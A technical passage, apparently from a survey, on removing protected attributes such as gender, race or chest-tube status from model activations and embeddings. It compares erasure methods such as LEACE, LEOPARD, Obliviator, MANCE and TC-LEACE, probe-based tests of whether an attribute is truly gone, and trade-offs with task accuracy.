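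Wrong guesses about the bias were one cause, since both versions of PRISM improved when the researchers supplied the correct shortcuts. Both still did worse than no edit. Mertia and colleagues point out that the directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length, which the classifier can still use. The edits may also have removed information about the cars. The descriptions used "urban" and "country" for both the cars and their surroundings, and it may be hard to remove one meaning of these words without the other. A later section covers cases where the attribute and the task are linked in this way.

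SEM-i did much better in the same study, but only under a different decision rule. It doesn't change the image embeddings, so a linear classifier trained on them has the same worst-group accuracy, 38.71%, with or without the edit. When Mertia and colleagues instead assigned each picture to the class with the most similar prompt, worst-group accuracy was 0% with the original prompts and 61.29% with SEM-i. Comparing SEM-i only with that 0% would overestimate its benefit, so a fair baseline is the best unedited system the user could have built for the task.

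The researchers were promoting their own method, which learns to move apart similar pictures from different classes and reached 81.18% in the worst group. However, they report tuning the settings of every competing method. UrbanCars contains no protected attributes, but the same thing could happen with them, for instance if an edit for gender led a classifier to rely more on age.

### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

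Most of the results above describe an edit at one strength, and another strength might have changed the ranking of the methods. A trade-off curve shows bias and cost at many strengths. For an edit along a direction $u$ with target value $c$, a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives

$$h'_{\alpha} = h + \alpha\,(c - u \cdot h)\,u .$$

At an edit strength of 0 nothing changes, and at 1 everyone has the same value along $u$. For feature edits, one can vary the number of features edited or move each value only part of the way to its replacement.

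The bias axis should usually show bias in the model's output. A newly trained probe is a poor measure for partial edits like this, because any edit with strength below 1 is reversible. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the gap between women and men along $u$ shrinks to a tenth, but so does the variation within each group, so a probe can compensate by multiplying its weight by ten. The probe's accuracy would stay about the same up to 0.9 and beyond, then drop suddenly at 1, while the gap in a hiring score that depends on $u$ would shrink steadily.

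Probe accuracy is more useful when each step removes whole dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) has results of this kind for Bias in Bios, with an edit that keeps between 200 and 50 dimensions. It can use one or more "kernels" to compare the groups' distributions. The table gives the accuracy of a gender probe and of a profession classifier, in per cent:

| Dimensions kept | One kernel: gender | One kernel: profession | Ten kernels: gender | Ten kernels: profession |
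|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.1 | 70.2 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| 150 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Using ten kernels and 200 dimensions makes gender harder to predict and profession easier to predict than using one kernel and 150, 100 or 50 dimensions, so it is a better choice than any of those three settings. One kernel with 200 dimensions is still an option for someone who wants another 1.7 points of accuracy on professions and accepts that gender will be easier to predict than with ten kernels.

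The curve for ten kernels also gets steeper. Going from 200 to 150 dimensions lowers accuracy on professions by 2.2 points for each point it takes off the gender probe's score. That ratio rises to 4 at the next step and almost 13 at the last. It makes sense to stop before the curve becomes so steep, unless someone has a strong reason to remove the last traces of gender.

Small differences between curves may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran common tests of sparse autoencoders five times each with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five such runs, two single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Targeted probe perturbation, Karvonen and colleagues' test of whether an edit for one class spares the others, had an average score of 0.094 when it removed 50 features. The smallest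 reliable difference in that score was 0.083. When 500 features were removed, both this test and spurious correlation removal gave lower scores to autoencoders with more training. Chanin advises against using either test to choose an autoencoder. Comparing the damage to different probes can still reveal side effects of a particular edit, but the comparison needs repeated runs.

A useful curve for a bias edit takes some preparation:

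1. Choose the bias measure, the task measure (preferably worst-group accuracy) and the highest acceptable cost before looking at any results.
2. Mark the unedited model. If the method passes on rebuilt activations, also mark the model with the autoencoder in place and no feature changed. The distance between these two points is the cost of the rebuild, and any fall in bias between them has nothing to do with the chosen features.
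3. Run the edit at five or more strengths, with several random seeds or data splits at each.
4. Draw a second curve for random features or directions, matched for how much they change the activations, and a third for the simplest alternative, such as deleting words from the input or training a linear classifier on the unedited embeddings.
5. Discard every setting for which another has both less bias and a lower cost.
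6. Among the settings within the cost limit, take the one with the least bias, and measure it again on people whose data played no part in the choice. The best of many noisy settings usually looks better than it is.

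## Testing whether the attribute is gone or only hidden from a probe

A low probe score may mean that the attribute is gone, or only that the probe was too weak to detect it. Anyone who claims that an edit removed gender therefore has to say which predictors can no longer detect it, in which layer, and after what retraining.

Whether a probe can recover the attribute depends on the probe and its training data, where in the network it is applied, and whether it was trained before or after the edit. A linear probe trained on 500 people may fail where a neural network trained on 500,000 succeeds. If an edit changes only the last token of Anna's resume in layer 12, layer 13 can still get her name from an earlier token, and gender may be predictable again. A probe trained before the edit may fail only because the edit shifted the activations, so a fair test uses a new probe trained after the edit.

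### Two early warnings

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained a network to predict things like whether a tweet's author was happy or sad. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the first network's activations, and the first network was trained to make the adversary fail. By the end of training, the adversary did barely better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its activations. Across four combinations of task and attribute, this classifier was right about 56% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is that the activations had kept changing while the adversary was learning, whereas the new classifier could train on fixed ones.

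Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a similar problem with debiased word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 2,500 most male-leaning and 2,500 most female-leaning words in the original Google News embedding and examined their vectors after applying the neutralize and equalize steps of Bolukbasi and colleagues. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of these words predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before debiasing. A clustering algorithm, which used no labels, split the 1,000 most biased words into male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy. The edit had removed the gender direction, but words stereotyped as the same gender were still close to each other.

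### Equal means and unequal spread

LEACE makes the group means equal but can leave other differences between the groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and after the edit one number in the activation is normally distributed in each group. Its mean is 0 for both, but its standard deviation is 3 for women and 1 for men. Logistic regression gives this number a weight of zero, and any linear score based on it has an AUROC of 0.5.

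A nonlinear probe can use the absolute value instead, because very high and very low values mostly belong to women. The best cut-off $t$ is where the two densities are equal:

$$e^{-t^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}\, e^{-t^2/18}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\tfrac{9}{4} \ln 3} \approx 1.57 .$$

If the probe predicts "woman" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57, it correctly classifies 60% of women and 88% of men, or 74% overall. Its AUROC is about 0.80.

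The network's later layers can do the same. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A linear probe on the next layer might then find gender even though one on the edited layer could not.

Even a linear decision can treat the groups differently here. If a model accepts every applicant whose value is above 1.57, it accepts 30% of women and 6% of men, and someone who guesses gender from these decisions is right 62% of the time. The LEACE theorem still holds, because it covers convex losses such as the one used in logistic regression but not the accuracy of a hard cut-off.

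### When a later classifier reveals the attribute

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied this problem in general. They measure how much a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can learn about the attribute $a$ from the activation $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to a) = \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log c(a) \right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log f(a \mid h) \right] .$$

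The first term is the loss of the best constant guess $c$, and the second is the loss of the best predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$. Activations are guarded up to $\varepsilon$ if the difference is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Log-linear guardedness is the case where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the models that logistic regression can produce.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier is trained on guarded activations for another task with two labels, such as "interview" and "reject", its predictions leak less than $\varepsilon$ about the attribute. The proof assumes that the activations are guarded against hard linear rules, which give one fixed probability on one side of a boundary and another on the other side. Guessing gender from a two-label decision means either following the decision or reversing it, and both are hard linear rules on the activations. If the decision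 leaked more than $\varepsilon$, a direct probe of this kind would too, which would contradict the assumption.

Equal means don't satisfy that assumption. In the example with unequal spread, the cut-off at 1.57 is a hard linear rule that predicts gender with 62% accuracy. So an employer who has applied LEACE can't rely on this theorem without checking hard cut-offs separately.

With more than two task labels, the leak can be complete. Suppose women's activations cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's around (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with all four clusters equally large. Both means are (0, 0), so logistic regression finds nothing. Now a classifier for four professions computes the scores

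$$x_1 + x_2, \quad -x_1 + x_2, \quad -x_1 - x_2, \quad x_1 - x_2$$

and picks the profession with the highest one. It assigns every woman to the first or third profession and every man to the second or fourth, so anyone who sees the predicted profession knows the person's gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear classifier with this property exists whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. They did not prove that training on professions would produce such a classifier. But their result refutes an earlier argument that the linearity of a language model's last layer prevents it from recovering an erased attribute. The layer computes linear scores, but the model then chooses the highest score among tens of thousands of tokens, which is a nonlinear step.

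### LEOPARD

Nonlinear erasers try to make the groups' whole distributions match. LEOPARD, the method of *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for an orthogonal projection $P$ that keeps $r$ dimensions and makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[k(Ph_F, Ph'_F)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(Ph_M, Ph'_M)\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(Ph_F, Ph_M)\right] .$$

Here $h_F$ and $h'_F$ are the activations of two random women, $h_M$ and $h'_M$ are those of two random men, and $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two activations grows. If both groups have the same distribution after the projection, a woman's activations are on average as similar to a man's as to another woman's, and the MMD is zero. The better of LEOPARD's two versions applies a form of LEACE first, because matching distributions this way does not reliably remove strong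 linear signals.

A projection can delete a direction but can't rescale it, so in the example with unequal spread, LEOPARD would have to delete the number altogether, along with anything else it represented. This helps to explain why LEOPARD also made professions harder to predict in Bias in Bios. On BERT's activations for that dataset, it lowered the accuracy of new gender probes from 99.4% to 55.9% when it kept 150 of 768 dimensions, and to 54.1% when it kept 50. Always guessing "male" gives 53.5%. Accuracy on the 28 professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5% with 150 dimensions and to 54.1% with 50.

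LEOPARD did worse on race in tweets, which were labelled as African-American or Standard American English. With 15 dimensions left, a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods that edit activations with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, lowered accuracy on race to 53.7% and left accuracy on sentiment at 73.9%.

The paper used only small neural networks of one standard design as attackers, running each five times. It also reports description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the attribute well. When accuracy is near chance, the two measures can disagree about which edit hides more. Gender was harder to learn after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (about 193), but the final accuracy was also higher after FaRM, at 58.8%.

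### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) used stronger attackers in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines with curved decision boundaries, and reported the highest accuracy that any of the ten achieved.

Neural networks could predict the attribute no better than chance from the output of an early version of Akbari and colleagues' method, but an SVM predicted it with about 80% accuracy. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The information had already been there, but the neural networks had failed to learn it.

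Older methods may also look less effective against stronger attackers. In the LEOPARD experiments, gender probes on BERT were 3 points above chance after KRaM and 5 points above after FaRM. Akbari and colleagues tested these and two other methods on the same kind of activations, and even after the best of the four, gender prediction was 8 points above chance. The two papers used separate implementations, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference, but LEOPARD's 54.1% might well rise under the same attack.

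Obliviator trains a small network to replace $h$ with a new vector $h'$. It measures dependence by searching for smooth functions $f$ and $g$ that make the covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left( f(h'),\, g(a) \right)$$

as large as possible. In the example with unequal spread, $f(x) = x^2$ would expose the difference that a linear function misses. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squares of a whole series of such covariances, and with suitable functions it is zero only if $h'$ and $a$ are independent. Training lowers the HSIC between $h'$ and the attribute and keeps it high between $h'$ and the original activation. If task labels are available, training also keeps it high between $h'$ and the task. A second step rearranges the result so that useful information is easier to preserve, and the two steps repeat many times.

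Obliviator works gradually, so Akbari and colleagues could measure how each further step of removal affected accuracy on sentiment. The table shows that accuracy, in per cent, as Obliviator lowered accuracy on race to 75%, 65% and 55%. The tweets were encoded by DeepMoji, a model trained on emojis, and Obliviator used no sentiment labels. The rows differ in how strongly race and sentiment are correlated. In the last row, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English.

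| Happy tweets in African-American English | No edit | Race at 75% | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

In the balanced data, removing most of the information about race lowered accuracy on sentiment by less than one point. In the 60% data, reducing accuracy on race from 75% to 65% lowered accuracy on sentiment by 1.7 points, and going from 65% to 55% lowered it by another 3.3 points. In the 80% data, each of these steps lowered accuracy on sentiment by more than 6 points.

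Computing time also rose towards the end. On BERT's representations of the biographies, without profession labels, lowering the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

Obliviator reduced all ten attackers to chance in the main experiments. Akbari and colleagues also tried a deeper neural network and random forests, which did no better than the original ten. By the end, the deeper network couldn't fit the gender labels of its own training data. This is stronger evidence that the attribute is gone than a low test score alone, since a probe that memorises its training set can also fail on new people.

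On biographies, the loss of accuracy depended on the language model. With activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels for training, accuracy at predicting professions fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from how a model represents gender and profession, not necessarily from a real-world link between them. That may be right, but training with profession labels and then testing on professions doesn't show whether the biographies' other content survived.

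Obliviator's new vectors also generally have a different number of dimensions from the original activations, so an editor can't simply put them back into the network to neutralise features. The method is better suited to embeddings that an organisation wants to share.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, keep the original dimensions and try to move each activation only in ways that real activations vary. Their method repeats these steps 60 times:

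1. Train a neural network to predict the attribute from the current activations, and retrain it every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, compute the direction in which this prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they differ from each other. Keep only the part of the erasure direction that lies along these.
4. Subtract a multiple of the activation's component along the resulting direction $u$, which has length one:

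$$h' = h - \lambda\,(u \cdot h)\,u .$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the largest value, up to a cap of 64, that moves the activation by no more than 10% of its average distance to those neighbours. It averaged about 29 in the text experiments, so a step often pushes the component well past zero instead of only removing it.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. This second step targets the kind of difference in the example with unequal spread.

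The tests used biographies and 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE alone, a new neural network still predicted gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Removing the two extra directions lowered this to 68.7%, so most of the gender information LEACE left behind was not in those two directions. MANCE++ lowered it to 53.9%, while accuracy in predicting professions fell by only 1.4 points on average.

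These results look much better than LEOPARD's, but the attack was weaker in several ways. The attacker was a single type of neural network with 128 hidden units, trained for 200 steps. The networks that guided the erasure had 512 hidden units and were trained for 800 steps, so the final test was easier to pass than the one MANCE had trained against. The researchers also used the test data to choose which round to report, picking the one where the attacker was closest to chance among all rounds within their limit on lost task accuracy.

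In nearly every model, accuracy on gender was also suspiciously close to the share of the larger group, within 0.1 points. A probe that guessed at random in the right proportions would be right only about 50% of the time, well below that share. Such a close match suggests that the probe gave everyone the same answer. It would do that if no information about gender remained, but also if it had failed to learn. With the early version of Obliviator, for example, neural networks missed information that an SVM could find.

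MANCE++ also appears to beat Obliviator, which left gender predictable in all 13 models when accuracy on professions was allowed to fall by at most 5 points. But both methods had only 7,200 of the dataset's roughly 400,000 biographies for training, and Obliviator may need more. The paper's two summary tables also give different counts of the text experiments in which Obliviator stayed within the strictest limit on lost accuracy, with 13 in one and all 39 in the other. An SVM attack on MANCE++ would be more informative than this comparison.

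| | LEOPARD | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Deletes dimensions | Computes a new vector | Moves each activation in small steps |
| Attackers | Neural networks, one design | Best of three neural networks and seven SVMs | One small neural network |
| Gender accuracy after the edit | 54.1% to 55.9% (chance 53.5%) | Chance | 53.9% (chance 53.9%) |
| Change in profession accuracy | −14.5 to −25.9 points | Mild with DeepSeek and profession labels, larger with BERT | −1.4 points |
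| Can the result go back into the network? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but each new input needs a search for neighbours |

Avitan and colleagues' control experiment gives better evidence for their main idea. When they let steps of about the same average strength go in any direction, 6 to 10 points of leakage remained and fewer settings stayed within the limits on lost accuracy. Staying close to natural activations therefore seems to help, at least against this attacker.

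### Outputs that no longer show the attribute

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that checking only whether a model still reports the attribute, without using probes, can be misleading. They trained tiny autoencoders to compress 16 input features into 4 numbers and rebuild the features from those numbers. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. They then trained the output for B towards zero while the other outputs continued to rebuild their features.

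With the compressed numbers held fixed, B's output became almost useless for detecting B, with an average AUROC of 0.505 over 100 models. Restoring one number, the output's offset, to its value before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815.

The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b)$, where $s$ is a score computed from the compressed numbers and $b$ is the offset. Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With an offset of −0.6, both outputs are 0. With an offset of −0.1, they are 0.4 and 0. Suppression had mostly pushed the score low enough that ReLU output zero.

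The recovery was real but partial. With the threshold set to give about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the cases where B was present. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also made the output larger, but this was not a real recovery, because the increase came mostly when B was absent and the AUROC was 0.159. A test for recovery therefore needs examples without the attribute as well as examples with it.

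The compressed numbers still contained B because they were fixed. When the researchers let them change during suppression, restoring the offset no longer worked (AUROC 0.501), and the AUROC of a linear probe on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of probe, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931. Adding a little noise reduced this to 0.502. The remaining signal was very weak, so a noisy later layer might be unable to use it, but a person who received the exact numbers could.

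Most of this weakening came from training the other outputs, because B disturbed their predictions without helping them. Further training can therefore hide or weaken an attribute even when nobody intended it to.

In these models, the linear edit LEACE lowered the AUROC for B to 0.502 without any retraining, but it more than doubled the error on A because both features used the same axis. Removing gender with a linear edit could likewise damage an unrelated feature that shares its axis.

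These results provide little evidence about how often large models behave like this. The features were independent and known in advance, and the researchers imposed the shared axis in the main experiment. When the models learned their own compression, restoring the offset raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, and with an extra layer only from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring the offset also required a saved copy of the earlier model. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in large language models follows the same pattern. For large models, the experiments are mainly a reason to test the activations even when the output looks clean.

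### A test protocol

1. Write the claim down before testing, for example: "No probe in this list, trained on 20,000 labelled resumes, predicts gender from layer 12 or any later layer better than chance."
2. Split the data by person into four parts: one to fit the edit, one to train the probes, one to choose their settings, and one for the final score. Scores on the data used to fit the edit don't count.
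3. Train new probes on the edited activations. Use a linear probe, neural networks of several sizes and seeds, SVMs with several settings, and boosted trees. Rescale the activations to a standard spread, and repeat the attack after reducing the number of dimensions.
4. Check that the probes can learn. Run them on the unedited activations, then plant a known nonlinear difference, such as a larger spread for one group along a random direction, and see whether they find it. Record training accuracy too.
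5. Repeat the whole attack with shuffled group labels. The best of ten probes will often land above chance by luck, and the shuffled runs show by how much.
6. Let the edited network run and probe every later layer. Cross-tabulate its final answers by group, both overall and for people with the same true task label, since a classifier with many labels can reveal what a linear probe misses.
7. Compare the edit with random edits that remove as many dimensions or move the activations as far.
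8. If anyone will retrain the later layers or fit a new classifier, do that as well and repeat steps 3 to 6.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained before the edit fails | The edit changed what this probe used | Whether a new probe would succeed |
| A new linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on new people | The group means are probably close | Differences in spread or shape, and hard cut-offs |
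| Neural networks fail but an SVM succeeds | The attribute is still there | Whether later layers use it |
| All probes fail, including on the planted difference | The probes are too weak | Everything about the edit |
| All probes fail but find the planted difference | The attribute is out of reach of these attackers with this much data | Stronger attackers, more data and other layers |
| The edited layer passes but a later one fails | The attribute arrived by another route, or the later layer made a hidden difference visible | Whether it affects the decision |
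| Random edits do equally well | The activations lost information of every kind | Whether the chosen features or directions mattered at all |
| The model no longer reports the attribute | The output changed | Whether the activations did |

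## What happens when the attribute and the task are correlated

Equal average activations for women and men overall do not guarantee equal averages among surgeons. If surgeons are more often men, no edit can achieve both and still let the model recognise surgeons with a linear rule. He and colleagues proved this in general and measured the consequences for the hospital that shares chest X-ray embeddings. There the task is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the attribute to hide is the presence of a chest tube, which drains the air around such a lung. The same mathematics applies, although a chest tube is not a protected attribute like gender.

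### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

The X-rays came from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had marked both collapsed lungs and tubes:

| | Tube | No tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 | 39.2% |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 | 1.1% |

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. Let $a = 1$ mean that there is a tube and $y = 1$ that the lung has collapsed. The strength of the association is

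$$\beta = P(y = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(y = 1 \mid a = 0) = 0.881 - 0.109 \approx 0.77 ,$$

and ranking the X-rays by diagnosis alone gives an AUROC for tubes of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|\beta| \approx 0.886$.

Embeddings that reveal the diagnosis therefore also reveal something about the tube. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this the fundamental leakage of a task. They prove that when an input doesn't fully determine its label, any representation useful for the task must reveal more than the fundamental leakage about some other attribute. That doesn't rule out protecting one particular attribute, as He and colleagues attempt to do.

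Conditional leakage is the information about tubes that the embeddings contain beyond what the diagnosis provides. To measure it, He and colleagues gave the attacker the true diagnosis and computed the AUROC for tubes separately among X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. They then averaged the two values, weighting each by the number of possible pairs of one X-ray with a tube and one without in that group. A value of 0.5 means that this attacker learned nothing more about tubes from the embeddings than it could from the diagnosis alone.

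A simpler check compares the accuracy of an ordinary attack with the accuracy of guessing the protected attribute from the task label alone. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) used it in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* to test a system for transmitting image and speech features. On CelebA, with smiling as the task, their attacker predicted sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% from the label alone. They concluded that the features reveal no more about sex than the task prediction does.

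According to He and colleagues, an attack proves conditional leakage if it predicts the protected attribute better than the label does, but proves nothing if it does worse. For example, suppose the diagnosis and the tube were two independent coin flips, and the embedding recorded only whether they matched. The embedding alone would be useless for guessing the tube, but combined with the diagnosis it would reveal the tube every time.

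### Why the means cannot be equal both overall and within each diagnosis

The proof needs only averages:

1. Take any linear score $s = w \cdot h + b$ of the edited embeddings. Suppose that the edit has made the means for patients with and without tubes equal within each diagnosis. The average score is then some number $g_1$ for all patients with a collapsed lung, tube or no tube, and $g_0$ for all the others.
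2. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, so their average score is $0.88\,g_1 + 0.12\,g_0$. For X-rays without a tube it is $0.11\,g_1 + 0.89\,g_0$.
3. These averages differ by $0.77\,(g_1 - g_0)$, or in general by $\beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$.
4. If the means are also equal overall, as after LEACE, this difference is zero. Since $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$.
5. The same holds for every linear score, so the mean embedding is the same with and without a collapsed lung. By the LEACE theorem, no linear model can then detect a collapsed lung better than a constant guess.

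So if a linear task signal survives LEACE, the means must differ within at least one diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that a collapsed lung raises the score by 1 whether or not there is a tube. Equal overall means then require scores like these:

| Average score | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |
| All X-rays in the column | 0.11 | 0.11 |

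The edit lowers the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77, so a treated collapsed lung looks almost healthy. It also helps an attacker who knows the diagnosis infer who has a tube, because a low score now suggests a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

More powerful erasers have the same problem. He and colleagues proved that if embeddings are completely independent of the tube but still contain information about the diagnosis, anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from them. This applies to nonlinear methods that aim for overall independence, such as those of Akbari and colleagues and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, can't avoid the conflict either, because it preserves the linear task signal by design.

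### Task-conditional LEACE

The covariance between the embeddings and the attribute has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, a) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) .$$

Here $q$ is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances between embedding and tube among X-rays without and with a collapsed lung. In these two groups, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares with a tube, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean embeddings. The terms with $c_0$ and $c_1$ measure how the embedding varies with the presence of a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The remaining term arises only because the diagnosis both affects the embedding and is associated with tubes.

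LEACE removes the single direction of the whole sum. This can harm performance on the task, because the sum includes $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference a linear model uses to detect a collapsed lung. It can also leave much of $c_0$ and $c_1$ in place, even when task and attribute are unrelated. For example, if a tube shifted the embedding one way in patients with a collapsed lung and the opposite way in the others, the two shifts could cancel in the sum, and LEACE would remove nothing.

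Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes the directions of $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\, \Pi_C\, W\,(h - \mu) .$$

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection, $\Pi_C$, which keeps the part of the whitened activation that lies in the plane spanned by $W c_0$ and $W c_1$. After the edit, patients with and without tubes have the same mean embedding within each diagnosis on the data used to fit it. Among edits that achieve this with a matrix multiplication and an added constant, TC-LEACE changes the embeddings least. It is fitted on X-rays labelled with both diagnosis and tube status, and can then be applied to new X-rays without either label. Eid and colleagues instead fit a separate edit for each task label and use the predicted label to choose which one to apply.

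TC-LEACE deliberately leaves in the association that runs through the diagnosis:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(h), a) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(h), y) .$$

A linear probe for tubes should therefore still beat chance after the edit, by detecting collapsed lungs. TC-LEACE also leaves any nonlinear differences within a diagnosis. Accuracy on the task can still drop if the direction that separates the diagnoses overlaps with the directions the edit removes.

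Someone who edits a hiring model has the same choice. After LEACE, any linear rule gives women and men the same average score. TC-LEACE equalises average scores only among equally qualified women and men, so it keeps the association between gender and qualification. Keeping that association makes sense if the employer trusts the labels that mark applicants as qualified. If those labels came from managers who underrated women, TC-LEACE would preserve the managers' bias.

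### The chest X-ray experiment

He and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on other chest X-rays. They kept three groups of patients separate: one to fit the edit and train models for the diagnosis, a smaller one to train attackers, and one for testing. The attackers were a logistic regression and a neural network, and the combined result uses whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROC values:

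| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, attacker who knows the diagnosis (conditional) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear model, treated lungs against X-rays with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
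| Linear model, untreated lungs against X-rays with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as LEACE guarantees, and the ordinary attack reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis reached 0.771, far above the 0.578 limit of chance that He and colleagues set by shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis.

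LEACE mostly harmed the performance of linear models. Their AUROC for collapsed lungs dropped by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from pairs in which only one patient had a tube. Treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones, as one would expect from the proof. A neural network's AUROC dropped by only 0.021. Its score for collapsed lungs still predicted which patients had tubes with an AUROC of 0.880, almost the same as the diagnosis itself, compared with 0.569 for the linear model's score. LEACE had therefore made the association between diagnosis and tube undetectable by linear models without removing it.

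The 0.880 is also higher than the 0.804 reached by the attackers trained to find tubes, so their results underestimate what the embeddings reveal, perhaps because they were trained on fewer patients.

TC-LEACE cut the linear model's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and left conditional leakage about the same. An ordinary attack makes TC-LEACE look worse, with a score of 0.857 compared with 0.804, but it counts as leakage what the diagnosis reveals about the protected attribute, which TC-LEACE keeps on purpose. Neither edit offers much privacy against a neural network that knows the diagnosis.

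Part of what TC-LEACE preserves may be a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives chest drains as an example of an artefact that models use instead of signs of disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found signs of the same problem in MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, MedCLIP's confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when a drain was present.

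The shortcut can't explain all of TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE, because TC-LEACE also did better at separating untreated collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor treatment. However, the unedited embeddings did best on that comparison. Neither edit would help a doctor find an untreated collapsed lung, which is probably the case where help matters most.

If the aim is a detector that ignores tubes, its activations can still represent them. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a model during training whenever its output responds to an unwanted concept, but let it keep representing that concept. They report ceiling-level worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays in which a shortcut and the diagnosis were confounded. The method requires training, so a hospital that only wants to edit finished embeddings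 can't use it.

Some of the X-ray evidence rests on very few images. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung, and pairs involving them made up just over half the weight of the conditional AUROC. The edit used about 100 such X-rays to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In this group, the logistic attacker did better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

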